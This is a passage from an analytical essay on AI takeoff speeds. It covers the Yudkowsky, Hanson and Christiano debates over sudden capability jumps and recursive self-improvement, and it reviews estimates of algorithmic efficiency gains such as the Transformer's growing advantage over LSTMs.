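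Sources also disagree somewhat about why nuclear weapons were such a jump. The forum essay attributes it to a threshold, since a fission bomb doesn't work at all until many breakthroughs come together. AI Impacts thinks the size of the jump comes mainly from the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in atomic nuclei. On the first explanation, a similar jump in AI would require a method that does nothing useful until all its parts are in place, while on the second it would only require that much better methods exist and that nobody has used them yet.

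The essay also argues that a jump can happen in a neglected field. The Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row partly because few people were working on flight. According to the essay, this probably doesn't apply to AI, where the economic rewards attract a lot of effort. But that effort can concentrate on one paradigm, and a promising alternative that only a handful of people study might be as neglected as flight was in 1900.

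### The Transformer and reasoning models

It is hard to say how many years of progress the Transformer was worth, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. The answer is different at the scale of 2017 than at today's, and part of the benefit arrived only as developers built bigger systems. A method like this could look unremarkable when it is published and then speed up progress for several years, without a jump on any particular date.

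Reasoning models such as o1, which Chan and colleagues cite in connection with novel paradigms, are a more recent test. By the definition above, they are a new paradigm inside deep learning, at least for problems with answers that a computer can check. The main change is in the source of data, because these models learn from their own attempts at problems as well as from human-written text. This helps with an expected data shortage. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. It is unclear how far the approach extends to fields such as biology, where checking an answer can be slow and expensive.

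Whether it was also a discontinuity depends on how the best models' abilities changed over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, about five months after the faster trend seems to have started. Epoch AI notes that the faster trend roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but the timing doesn't establish the cause.

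The scores don't show a leap. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini scored 136.6 points in September 2024 and the full o1 model scored 142.7 in December. At the old rate of 8 points a year, that 6-point gain would have taken nine months. It took just over three, so by AI Impacts' method o1 was about six months ahead of the previous trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the next record holders in the reasoning series, added only about 2 points each, reaching 144.6 in March 2025 and 147.1 in April.

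But small steps at a faster rate add up. After two years at 15 points a year instead of 8, the best model would be 14 points above the old trend, or about 21 months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI also tested how well several types of curve predicted data it had held back. On three of four measures of AI ability, two separate straight lines did best, which suggests that the rate of progress changed at some point rather than continuing to increase.

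A sudden change of this kind would be discontinuous by the forum essay's definition, but it was not by AI Impacts' measure. The index adds some uncertainty, because a point may not represent the same improvement at both ends of the scale, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Still, o1 scored 6 points higher than o1-mini, and it would have had to score about 80 points higher to be ten years ahead of the old trend.

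## Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on sudden jumps

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Hanson expected the change to spread through the whole economy, as industrialization did. Yudkowsky expected one system to race ahead within hours to a few years. In 2021, Yudkowsky had much the same argument with Paul Christiano. Little of either debate is about replacements for deep learning. But the three disagree about whether one discovery can put a system far ahead of everything before it, and a replacement could cause a jump only if that is possible.

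### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky made his fullest case in the 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which recast Good's explosion as a question about returns. The paper illustrates this question with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The AI counterpart of these immediate neutrons is the returns that need no new chip factories, such as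 those from better software and rented computers. Yudkowsky thinks these alone would push k far above 1.

He gets there in roughly these steps.

1. Evolution kept improving the brains of human ancestors at a steady or rising pace, so each gain can't have been much harder to find than the last.
2. Most of the gains came from better algorithms in the brain. If enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, evolution could have done it quickly.
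3. Evolution makes random changes without foresight, so engineers who can plan should find similar improvements with less effort.
4. Human thinking is far from the best possible, and there is no known reason for improvements to become suddenly harder just above the human level.
5. Evolution didn't get better at designing brains as brains improved, but an AI that designs AI does. The same series of improvements would therefore come faster and faster.
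6. At some point a system goes from stalling without human help to improving itself without levelling off.

The fossil record loosely supports the first step. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky adds an argument from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and it needs about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation worth 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance and needs about 875 generations, while one worth 0.03 per cent has a 0.06 per cent chance and needs about 87,500. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so evolution would have slowed almost to a halt if each improvement had helped much less than the one before.

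Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which in humans is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Evolution should divide energy among organs so that a little extra energy is worth about the same in each. A better algorithm lets a smaller brain do the same work, so if extra thinking had been worth little, the saved energy would have gone to something else, such as the immune system. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

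This is decent evidence against steeply falling returns, at least for evolution. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because fitness is not the same as skill at designing minds. Yudkowsky also accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified over the period, so some of the progress came from stronger selection rather than easier improvements. The first five steps also support acceleration, not a jump. If steady effort produces steady gains, effort that grows with the gains produces a smooth, steepening curve, much as in Forethought's equations when r is above 1.

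A discovery comes in at the sixth step, where Yudkowsky lists three ways the process might start: researchers make a basic breakthrough that lets an AI understand and redesign more of itself, a population of self-modifying programs reaches it by chance, or someone with money runs a workable algorithm on an unprecedented amount of computation. He guesses that the system would need to be much more capable than an improved version of today's automatic program optimisers, but could be significantly less capable than a fast machine version of the mathematician John von Neumann. Only the first route needs a new paradigm. Steven Byrnes has since made a version of the argument that centres on such a paradigm, based on one simple undiscovered algorithm.

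Yudkowsky expects the first such system to get far ahead of its rivals, partly because the AI designs of 2013 were so varied that projects could not easily share improvements. Sharing has become easier since the Transformer became standard, because a trick that works for one model often works for another. A company that secretly switched to a new architecture might gain such a lead for a while. Yudkowsky had already moved some way towards Hanson's view on sharing in 2013, because open-source chess programs had progressed faster by exchanging improvements.

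He also thinks that better-designed minds are worth more than faster or larger ones, which in turn are worth more than additional ones. No number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. This is a problem for Forethought's S, which is undefined for a researcher so clever that no number of copies of a less clever one could replace it.

A smarter researcher's advantage depends on how the values of ideas are distributed. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) describes two extremes. If the value of each idea is an independent random draw, AI doesn't help at all, because the only way to find a good idea is to test many. If the values have an underlying structure, AI could help a great deal by predicting where to look. Yudkowsky's third step requires something like the second case to hold for learning algorithms.

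### Hanson's case for many small innovations

In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson argued from the history of growth. He counted perhaps four times that growth had permanently sped up: with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. If the pattern held, another change could come within a century, take a few years at most, and leave output doubling every week to month. Hanson therefore also expected very fast change, but he thought the whole economy would grow faster, without a jump in what any one system could do.

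Hanson's main reason for doubting a sudden jump is that innovation is rarely lumpy: most of its value comes from many small advances rather than a few huge ones. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks that academic fields may have simple essences, but that organisms and industries improve through many small changes, and that intelligence is probably more like an organism. He reads the research on human uniqueness the same way, and attributes language and culture to several modest changes to the brain. On this view, a capable AI needs many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, and no single insight can replace them.

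Yudkowsky later offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than its predecessors by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of Go. Hanson answered that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He then proposed testing whether machine learning is lumpier than other sciences by checking whether a few papers collect an unusually large share of its citations. A paper in *Science* had found nearly the same distribution in most disciplines once each paper's citations were divided by its field's average. This is a rather weak test, because citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its contribution. Hanson mentions that possibility but considers it unlikely.

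A series of small innovations can still produce a sudden jump in performance. Like the first atomic bomb, an AI might need a hundred modest ideas and perform badly until the last one is in place. Hanson's evidence about the size of innovations is consistent with both this case and steady improvement.

Yudkowsky's more general objection to extrapolating past growth, which he took from the economist Robert Lucas, was that a trend depends on the conditions that produced it. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the US central bank tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Human engineers doubled computing power about every 18 months, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for that trend to continue unchanged with engineers who think a million times as fast and live through a year in 31 seconds. Hanson replied that theories about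 unfamiliar things are far too easy to invent, so people should insist on concepts that have already proved useful on familiar things.

Both points seem right, and takeoff models now combine them by using estimates of the returns to research and letting the number of researchers grow. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about speed but leaves open his complaint about quality, since the estimates come from periods when all researchers were human.

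### Christiano's case for cruder versions first

Christiano (2018) observes in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build it, someone will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, so the transformation should begin before the incredibly intelligent one exists. Christiano therefore expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

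Christiano argues that systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it. Companies now use AI for a growing part of their research but still need human researchers, which is the kind of intermediate stage he predicted. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky can also accept that a weak form of AI self-improvement comes first and an abrupt jump follows.

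The size of the field matters to this argument. A few people working on a neglected problem, like the Wright brothers, can find large improvements. When thousands of people work on a problem and stand to make a lot of money from it, they make the easy improvements as soon as these become possible, and each new discovery is small relative to what the field already has. AI has become one of the most heavily funded fields in the world, so on this view sudden jumps should be less likely now than they were in 2012.

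Christiano argued that most new technologies start out worse than the ones they replace and need years of work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new technology until it is ahead, but in a large one, investors usually invest heavily well before then. His examples include solar power, digital computers, cars and deep learning itself. Observers could then watch two continuous curves approach each other and estimate when they would cross. He expected the same to happen if something replaced deep learning. In 2021, he thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, and rather unlikely within five.

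Christiano was not certain of a slow takeoff. In the same discussions, he gave about a 30 per cent chance that output would double within one year without first doubling within four years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky expected.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees are the hardest case for Christiano. Humans share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees, yet humans build nuclear plants and chimpanzees don't build even plants a tenth as good. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long a comparable jump in AI would take. The transition from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which would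 count as a fast takeoff, though Alexander calls the comparison very forced.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. The abilities this favored overlap only a little with those that later gave humans their advantage. Evolution could therefore have gone a long time without making simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make useful systems. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap, but only because the owners had neglected something obvious.

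Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. He argued that selection for chipping flint and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also do nuclear physics, so a small change to a brain's design can bring in many abilities at once. He conceded that progress might be smoother for systems like GPT-3, which learn many shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data. He called these another route to some of the same abilities, but said that the deeper kind of generality still exists and someone could still find it. This part of the 2021 debate comes closest to the idea of a successor to deep learning, because it allows smooth progress until someone finds a different kind of system.

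Neither reply refutes the other. A comment on the forum post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out that such changes very probably existed, since humans evolved, so the question is whether AI developers would miss the equivalent ones. If developers optimise for usefulness, as Christiano claims, they are less likely to miss them, but optimising for something doesn't guarantee finding the best way to do it, especially while nearly all the effort goes into one paradigm. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply but reports only a small shift towards expecting very fast takeoff as a result, and Alexander came to think that the analogy deserves little weight.

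### Whether a crowded field can miss a large idea

Yudkowsky doubts that competition finds good ideas as reliably as Christiano assumes. In the 2021 dialogues he drew on the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that successful start-ups rest on "secrets", important truths that hardly anyone believes. Yudkowsky thinks a world of efficient competition would have few secrets and that the real world clearly has many, as its poor preparation for Covid-19 shows. He also asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin, had 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions, and he knew of none.

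A related objection is that Christiano's rule depends on how the field is defined. A commenter on the dialogues pointed out that flight was a fairly crowded field in 1900 because of balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight was not. After any surprise, one can call the field uncrowded by defining it narrowly around the winning idea. If a new learning algorithm caused a jump, people could defend Christiano's rule by saying that the algorithm's area was uncrowded even though AI as a whole was crowded, but the rule would not have predicted anything.

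Christiano answered that jumps from neglected areas do happen but make up a small share of progress, however one measures it. If the objection were right, he said, it should apply equally to solar panels and rockets, where most gains have been gradual. His rule is therefore a claim about frequencies, which makes it easier to test. But it can only make a particular jump improbable, not rule it out, and it will be less persuasive to someone who has independent reasons to think that a much better algorithm exists.

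Yudkowsky also denies that nearly having a technology means having nearly as much impact. In Alexander's illustration, an AI's IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Regulation could make the jump in impact larger, for example if governments kept self-driving cars off the roads for years while someone developed a much more powerful system in private. This argument concerns the effects of AI progress, so it doesn't require a new paradigm.

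### The graph of Transformers and LSTMs

The most specific exchange of 2021 was about the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), previously the leading language networks, to Transformers. Christiano had said that this was not an example of a jump, because the measured gain was not that large. He would be surprised, though, by an innovation that turned an approach that no longer benefited from scale into one that still did.

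Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought this described the Transformer. He pointed to a graph from OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws in which the performance of LSTMs levels off at around 100 million parameters while Transformers keep improving. Without the Transformer, he argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on an LSTM version of GPT-3, seen little benefit and stopped, and language modelling would have become a mature, slow-moving technology. The longer this lasted, the more unused computing power a better architecture could have exploited at once.

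In his reply, Christiano distinguishes three cases. If the old method's performance starts to flatten at the scale researchers are using, he doesn't expect a hard takeoff, because the new method is only slightly ahead when they switch. If the old method stops improving much at 10^25 FLOP, researchers are working with 10^30, and the new method brings a speed-up of more than a factor of ten, he agrees that the result would be a hard takeoff, because the new method could use five orders of magnitude of computation that the old one had wasted. In the third case, AI research uses a small part of the world's chips until a modest improvement makes it worth using many more. Christiano thinks this is a bet about spending, and that most of the feasible increase would already have happened by then.

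His second case is hard to reach by ordinary commercial means, because nobody would pay for 10^30 FLOP of training with a method that stops improving at 10^25. But companies also buy chips to run their systems for customers, and after full automation they would use those chips to run millions of AI researchers. A company could move the chips to training if someone found a method that could use them.

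So far, the Transformer doesn't look like the stalled method in this case, since the best scores on Epoch AI's index have kept rising as training runs have grown. It could still have stalled on particular abilities that a broad index misses, such as doing tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Christiano also rejected Branwen's account of what would have happened without the Transformer. By 2017, researchers had been combining LSTMs with attention for years, so someone might well have taken the next step soon afterwards. The size of the jump depends on this alternative history, which nobody can observe. If the Transformer was a few months ahead of similar ideas, it was part of a steady sequence, but if it was ten years ahead, Branwen is closer to the truth.

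### Evidence and the choice of comparison

Some of these disagreements are about things researchers can measure. They can check whether a method still improves with scale, and how much a new one beats it by at the largest affordable scale. They can also record how good past replacements were when serious investment in them began, which would test Christiano's claim that the new curve is usually visible before it crosses the old one. How much evolution gained from better brains is also a factual question, though the evidence is poor.

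Other steps depend on what AI is compared with. Alexander calls the habit of answering one analogy with another "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky prefers Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, while Christiano prefers the industrial revolution, chess programs, ships and world output. Both sets of examples are real, and each supports the person who chose it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticises the use of such comparisons. Looking up how long similar projects took corrects people's known tendency to underestimate how long their own will take, but the essay doubts that extrapolating from past economic eras can constrain expectations in the same way.

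Even people who accept base rates get very different numbers from them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere surveyed technologies without specifically looking for jumps and estimated that about 24 per cent had one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 per cent. He argued that AI has no equivalent of the new physics behind nuclear weapons, that people have worked on it for 60 years, and that a jump at about the human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point. Someone who thinks that general intelligence needs a different kind of algorithm would reject the first reason, because that algorithm would be AI's equivalent of the new physics.

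Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 dialogues, argued that AI improving AI already gives accelerating progress without any jump. For a leap of a kind that is extremely rare in computer science to happen at exactly the same time would require a "separate, additional miracle". This is a strong objection to a leap that humans happen to make just as takeoff begins, but a weaker one if automated researchers make it. If they did 50 years of ordinary research in two, they would also make the rare large discoveries that humans would have needed 50 years to reach, so the timing would no longer be a coincidence.

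## How much past algorithmic innovations improved AI

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagreed in part about how large single advances in AI have been. Researchers can measure an advance by how much computation it saves at equal performance. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a score and the new one needs 10^19, the gain is 10-fold. The measured gain depends on the test, the target score, and how much effort went into tuning the old method.

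### The overall rate

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early estimate for image recognition. It compares the FLOP needed to train well-known network designs to AlexNet's accuracy, and finds that efficiency rose 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling about every 16 months. The gain came in steps, with GoogLeNet (2014) 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet and later networks reaching 11, 21, 25 and finally 44 times.

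The result depends on when AlexNet's training is assumed to end. AlexNet got within a fraction of a per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The estimate also starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time achievements account for more of AI's progress than the later savings in computation. For example, scaling up an early game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation.

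In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated progress statistically instead of by retraining models. They collected test results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each unit of model size and data becomes more useful by a constant percentage every year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, while the computation that developers used grew about a million-fold.

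Ho and colleagues warn that their data don't directly show a 22,000-fold gain. Their preferred model also assumes that an innovation helps equally at every scale. Versions that let the scaling exponents change over time fitted the data almost as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the assumption is right.

More recent estimates are higher and even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, puts the gain at about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This estimate includes gains from the training that follows the initial text prediction. The post also accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study treated all companies' software as equally good at any given time, and that correcting this might make the growth rate as much as 9 times slower.

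The highest published figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, because their developers probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. Progress looks faster when a new model is compared with an inefficient one. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation, which would imply a gain of 5^12, or over 200 million-fold, if it continued for a year.

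| Source | Systems | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | about 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Recent language models, best guess | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |

If training became 10 times as efficient every year, it should have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's post argues that this is hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Part of the explanation may be that some innovations save more computation when developers use more of it.

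### The arithmetic of a gain that grows

Suppose that the removable part of the error falls as C^(−0.05) with an old method and as C^(−0.06) with a new one. Measure C in units of the computation at which they perform equally well, say 10^15 FLOP. The old method matches the new one when

C_old^(−0.05) = C_new^(−0.06), so C_old = C_new^1.2

and the saving is C_old / C_new = C_new^0.2. At C_new = 10^5, which is 10^20 FLOP in this example, the new method saves a factor of 10. At C_new = 10^10, or 10^25 FLOP, it saves a factor of 100. Nobody has to discover anything in between.

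The difference looks much smaller when measured in error instead of computation. At 10^25 FLOP, the new method's removable error is only about 21 per cent lower than the old one's. Errors fall so slowly as training runs grow that matching even a small reduction in error takes much more computation. This is also true of constant gains. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer typically reduced the error by 4.6 per cent, which was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much computation.

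The reduction in computation also depends on which method's computation is held fixed. If the old method uses 10^10 units, the new one needs 10^(10 × 5/6) to match it, which is a 46-fold reduction instead of a 100-fold one. A gain reported "at" some amount of computation can refer to either method's computation.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested directly whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained small LSTMs and Transformers on web text, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. After subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable error, they fitted a curve to the remaining error and found an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers.

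In these runs, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a high level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves gives a saving of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the study takes as typical of notable models in 2023. With a 352-fold saving, a Transformer trained with about 4 × 10^19 FLOP would match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22. If the Transformer were instead trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need several thousand times as much computation to match it.

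Other estimates of the Transformer's gain are mostly lower. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 translation network to match its performance. It needed only 9 times less than Google's 2016 translation system, which already combined LSTMs with attention. Ho and colleagues' 7.2-fold estimate is for training runs of 10^25 FLOP, far larger than those of 2017, and has a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate is still 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP, because their model uses the same scaling exponents for both architectures.

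The extrapolation to 2023 is much weaker evidence. The experiments stopped near 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's post calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by widening and narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent. Their estimate of total progress since the LSTM, 3,360-fold in the main case, then ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Better tuning of LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

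The study also can't settle whether LSTMs would have stalled, which Branwen and Christiano disagreed about. In the graph they discussed, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), LSTMs level off at around 100 million parameters, but the largest LSTM in the newer study had only about 20 million. Up to that size, LSTMs kept improving, though more slowly than Transformers.

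### Corrected scaling laws, mixtures of experts and optimisers

DeepMind's 2022 revision of the scaling laws changed how developers divide computation between a larger network and more training data. Following the 2020 laws, a developer with ten times the computation would have made the network about 5.4 times as large and used only about 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3. Later researchers traced the mistake to details of the 2020 experiments, such as the small size of the models.

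Unusually, this gain grows with scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules perform almost equally well at 10^20 FLOP, near the scale Kaplan's team studied, but the saving is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 7-fold at 10^23. Ho and colleagues estimate a 2- to 4-fold saving for the largest models of their time. These figures assume that developers followed the old rule, which isn't clear for many models.

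A mixture of experts is a network with many parallel sub-networks, only a few of which process each word, so it can have far more parameters without doing far more arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the saving at about 2-fold, based on earlier comparisons, and treat it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disagrees, citing one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20-fold at 10^20. Both studies found that the saving grows with scale, but their estimates of its size differ a lot.

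DeepSeek-V3 is a practical example. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that its final training run took 2.8 million hours on reduced-performance chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1-405B. It attributes this efficiency to a mixture of experts, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic, and notes that the most useful of these innovations work best at scale. However, the commenter on MIRI's post considered Llama 3.1-405B inefficient, so part of the 11-fold difference may reflect a weak baseline.

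Optimisers, the rules that turn measured errors into changes to the network's parameters, seem to behave differently. Gundlach and colleagues compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for every parameter, with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each one. AdamW reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, and the two had almost the same scaling exponent, though training with SGD was less stable. The study covers innovations only up to 2023, which excludes newer optimisers such as Muon.

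Smaller changes to the Transformer added little. In separate tests, a newer activation function (the rule that a layer applies to its sums) made training 17 per cent more efficient, and a better way of encoding word order made it 44 per cent more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains from four such changes predicts a 3.55-fold saving, but making all four at once gave only a 1.33-fold saving. Parts that were developed together depend on each other, so removing one makes it look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T.

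| Innovation | Estimated saving | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 7.9-fold in small runs, 352-fold extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Yes |
| 2022 scaling laws | Almost none at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | About 2-fold, or 7- to 20-fold | Disputed |
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67-fold | Apparently not |
| Four smaller Transformer changes together | 1.33-fold | Apparently not |

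### Most proposed improvements fail under equal conditions

The innovations above are the ones that developers kept. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) asked why developers had kept so few of the proposed changes to the Transformer. They tested more than 40 of these changes in the same software and with the same training recipe, on a model of about 220 million parameters, and most brought no improvement. The original tests may have used settings that happened to suit the changes, or a poorly tuned baseline.

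*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer proposals and models of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two proposals passed a strict statistical test. For one of those two, all three attempts to train a model of 3 billion parameters broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A proposal that works at one size can therefore fail in a model less than three times as large.

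In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues compared how ten architectures scale under shared conditions. The architectures scaled differently, and the best one depended on model size. A test at one size, such as Narang's, could therefore have missed changes that help only in larger models.

Both results partly fit Hanson's view. Many small ideas exist, but most contribute nothing lasting, and most of those that survive contribute little. However, the few large gains account for most of the measured total, which is closer to the lumpy progress that Hanson considered rare.

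### What the long-run total consists of

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the tested innovations together made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers contributed 72 per cent of this gain and the revised scaling laws another 16 per cent. The other tested innovations together contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large, and better data or better ways of splitting text into tokens could account for the difference.

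The Transformer's share depends on larger training runs. Forethought used an earlier version of the study, which had higher totals, to compare actual progress from 2017 to 2025 with a hypothetical in which training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. With computation growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With training runs fixed, it would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the one-time switch to Transformers.

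The choice of comparison can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more computation, the model's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow at all, assuming a constant 2-fold gain. Both calculations are correct, and the developer uses no new ideas after the first year.

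Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Leaning heavily on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, he argues that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and correct scaling, add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30 per cent a year. He describes Epoch's 8-month halving time as mostly an artefact, because it counts the Transformer's growing advantage as a stream of new improvements. He puts the rest of the progress into other categories:

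- methods that let models handle long passages without running out of memory, which he considers important but can't quantify;
- better use of particular chips, which has a ceiling because a chip can't be more than fully used;
- better training data, including examples written by paid experts or generated by stronger models;
- changes that enable new abilities, such as learning to reason by trial and error.

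Byrnes also doubts a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, because he suspects double-counting. For example, a company might use 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buy more chips, drop to 40 per cent because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then work its way back to 60. Its engineers have achieved a real 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who also counts the new chips in full will count that gain twice.

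As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He splits this drop into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of chips and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. Byrnes presents the whole analysis as tentative and says he is far from an expert on language models.

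Byrnes's categories are open to dispute. A commenter on an earlier version of his post pointed out that fine-tuning and trial-and-error learning can count as efficiency gains, because they let a much smaller model match a larger one trained without them. Epoch AI's post reports an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have achieved. It agrees with Byrnes that data has mattered a great deal and mentions DistilBERT, a model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. But imitation requires a stronger model to exist first, so it reduces the computation needed to catch up more than it raises the best achievable performance.

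This matters for takeoff because Byrnes expects a new paradigm to approach its limits quickly. He thinks language models support that view, since few large improvements to the core method followed the Transformer. The evidence is mixed, because researchers followed the wrong scaling rule for two years and improving the training data took years. The same data strengthen the worry that estimates of r are too high because larger training runs produced some of the gains, though a faster overall rate would raise r.

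### Whether any innovation was a discontinuity

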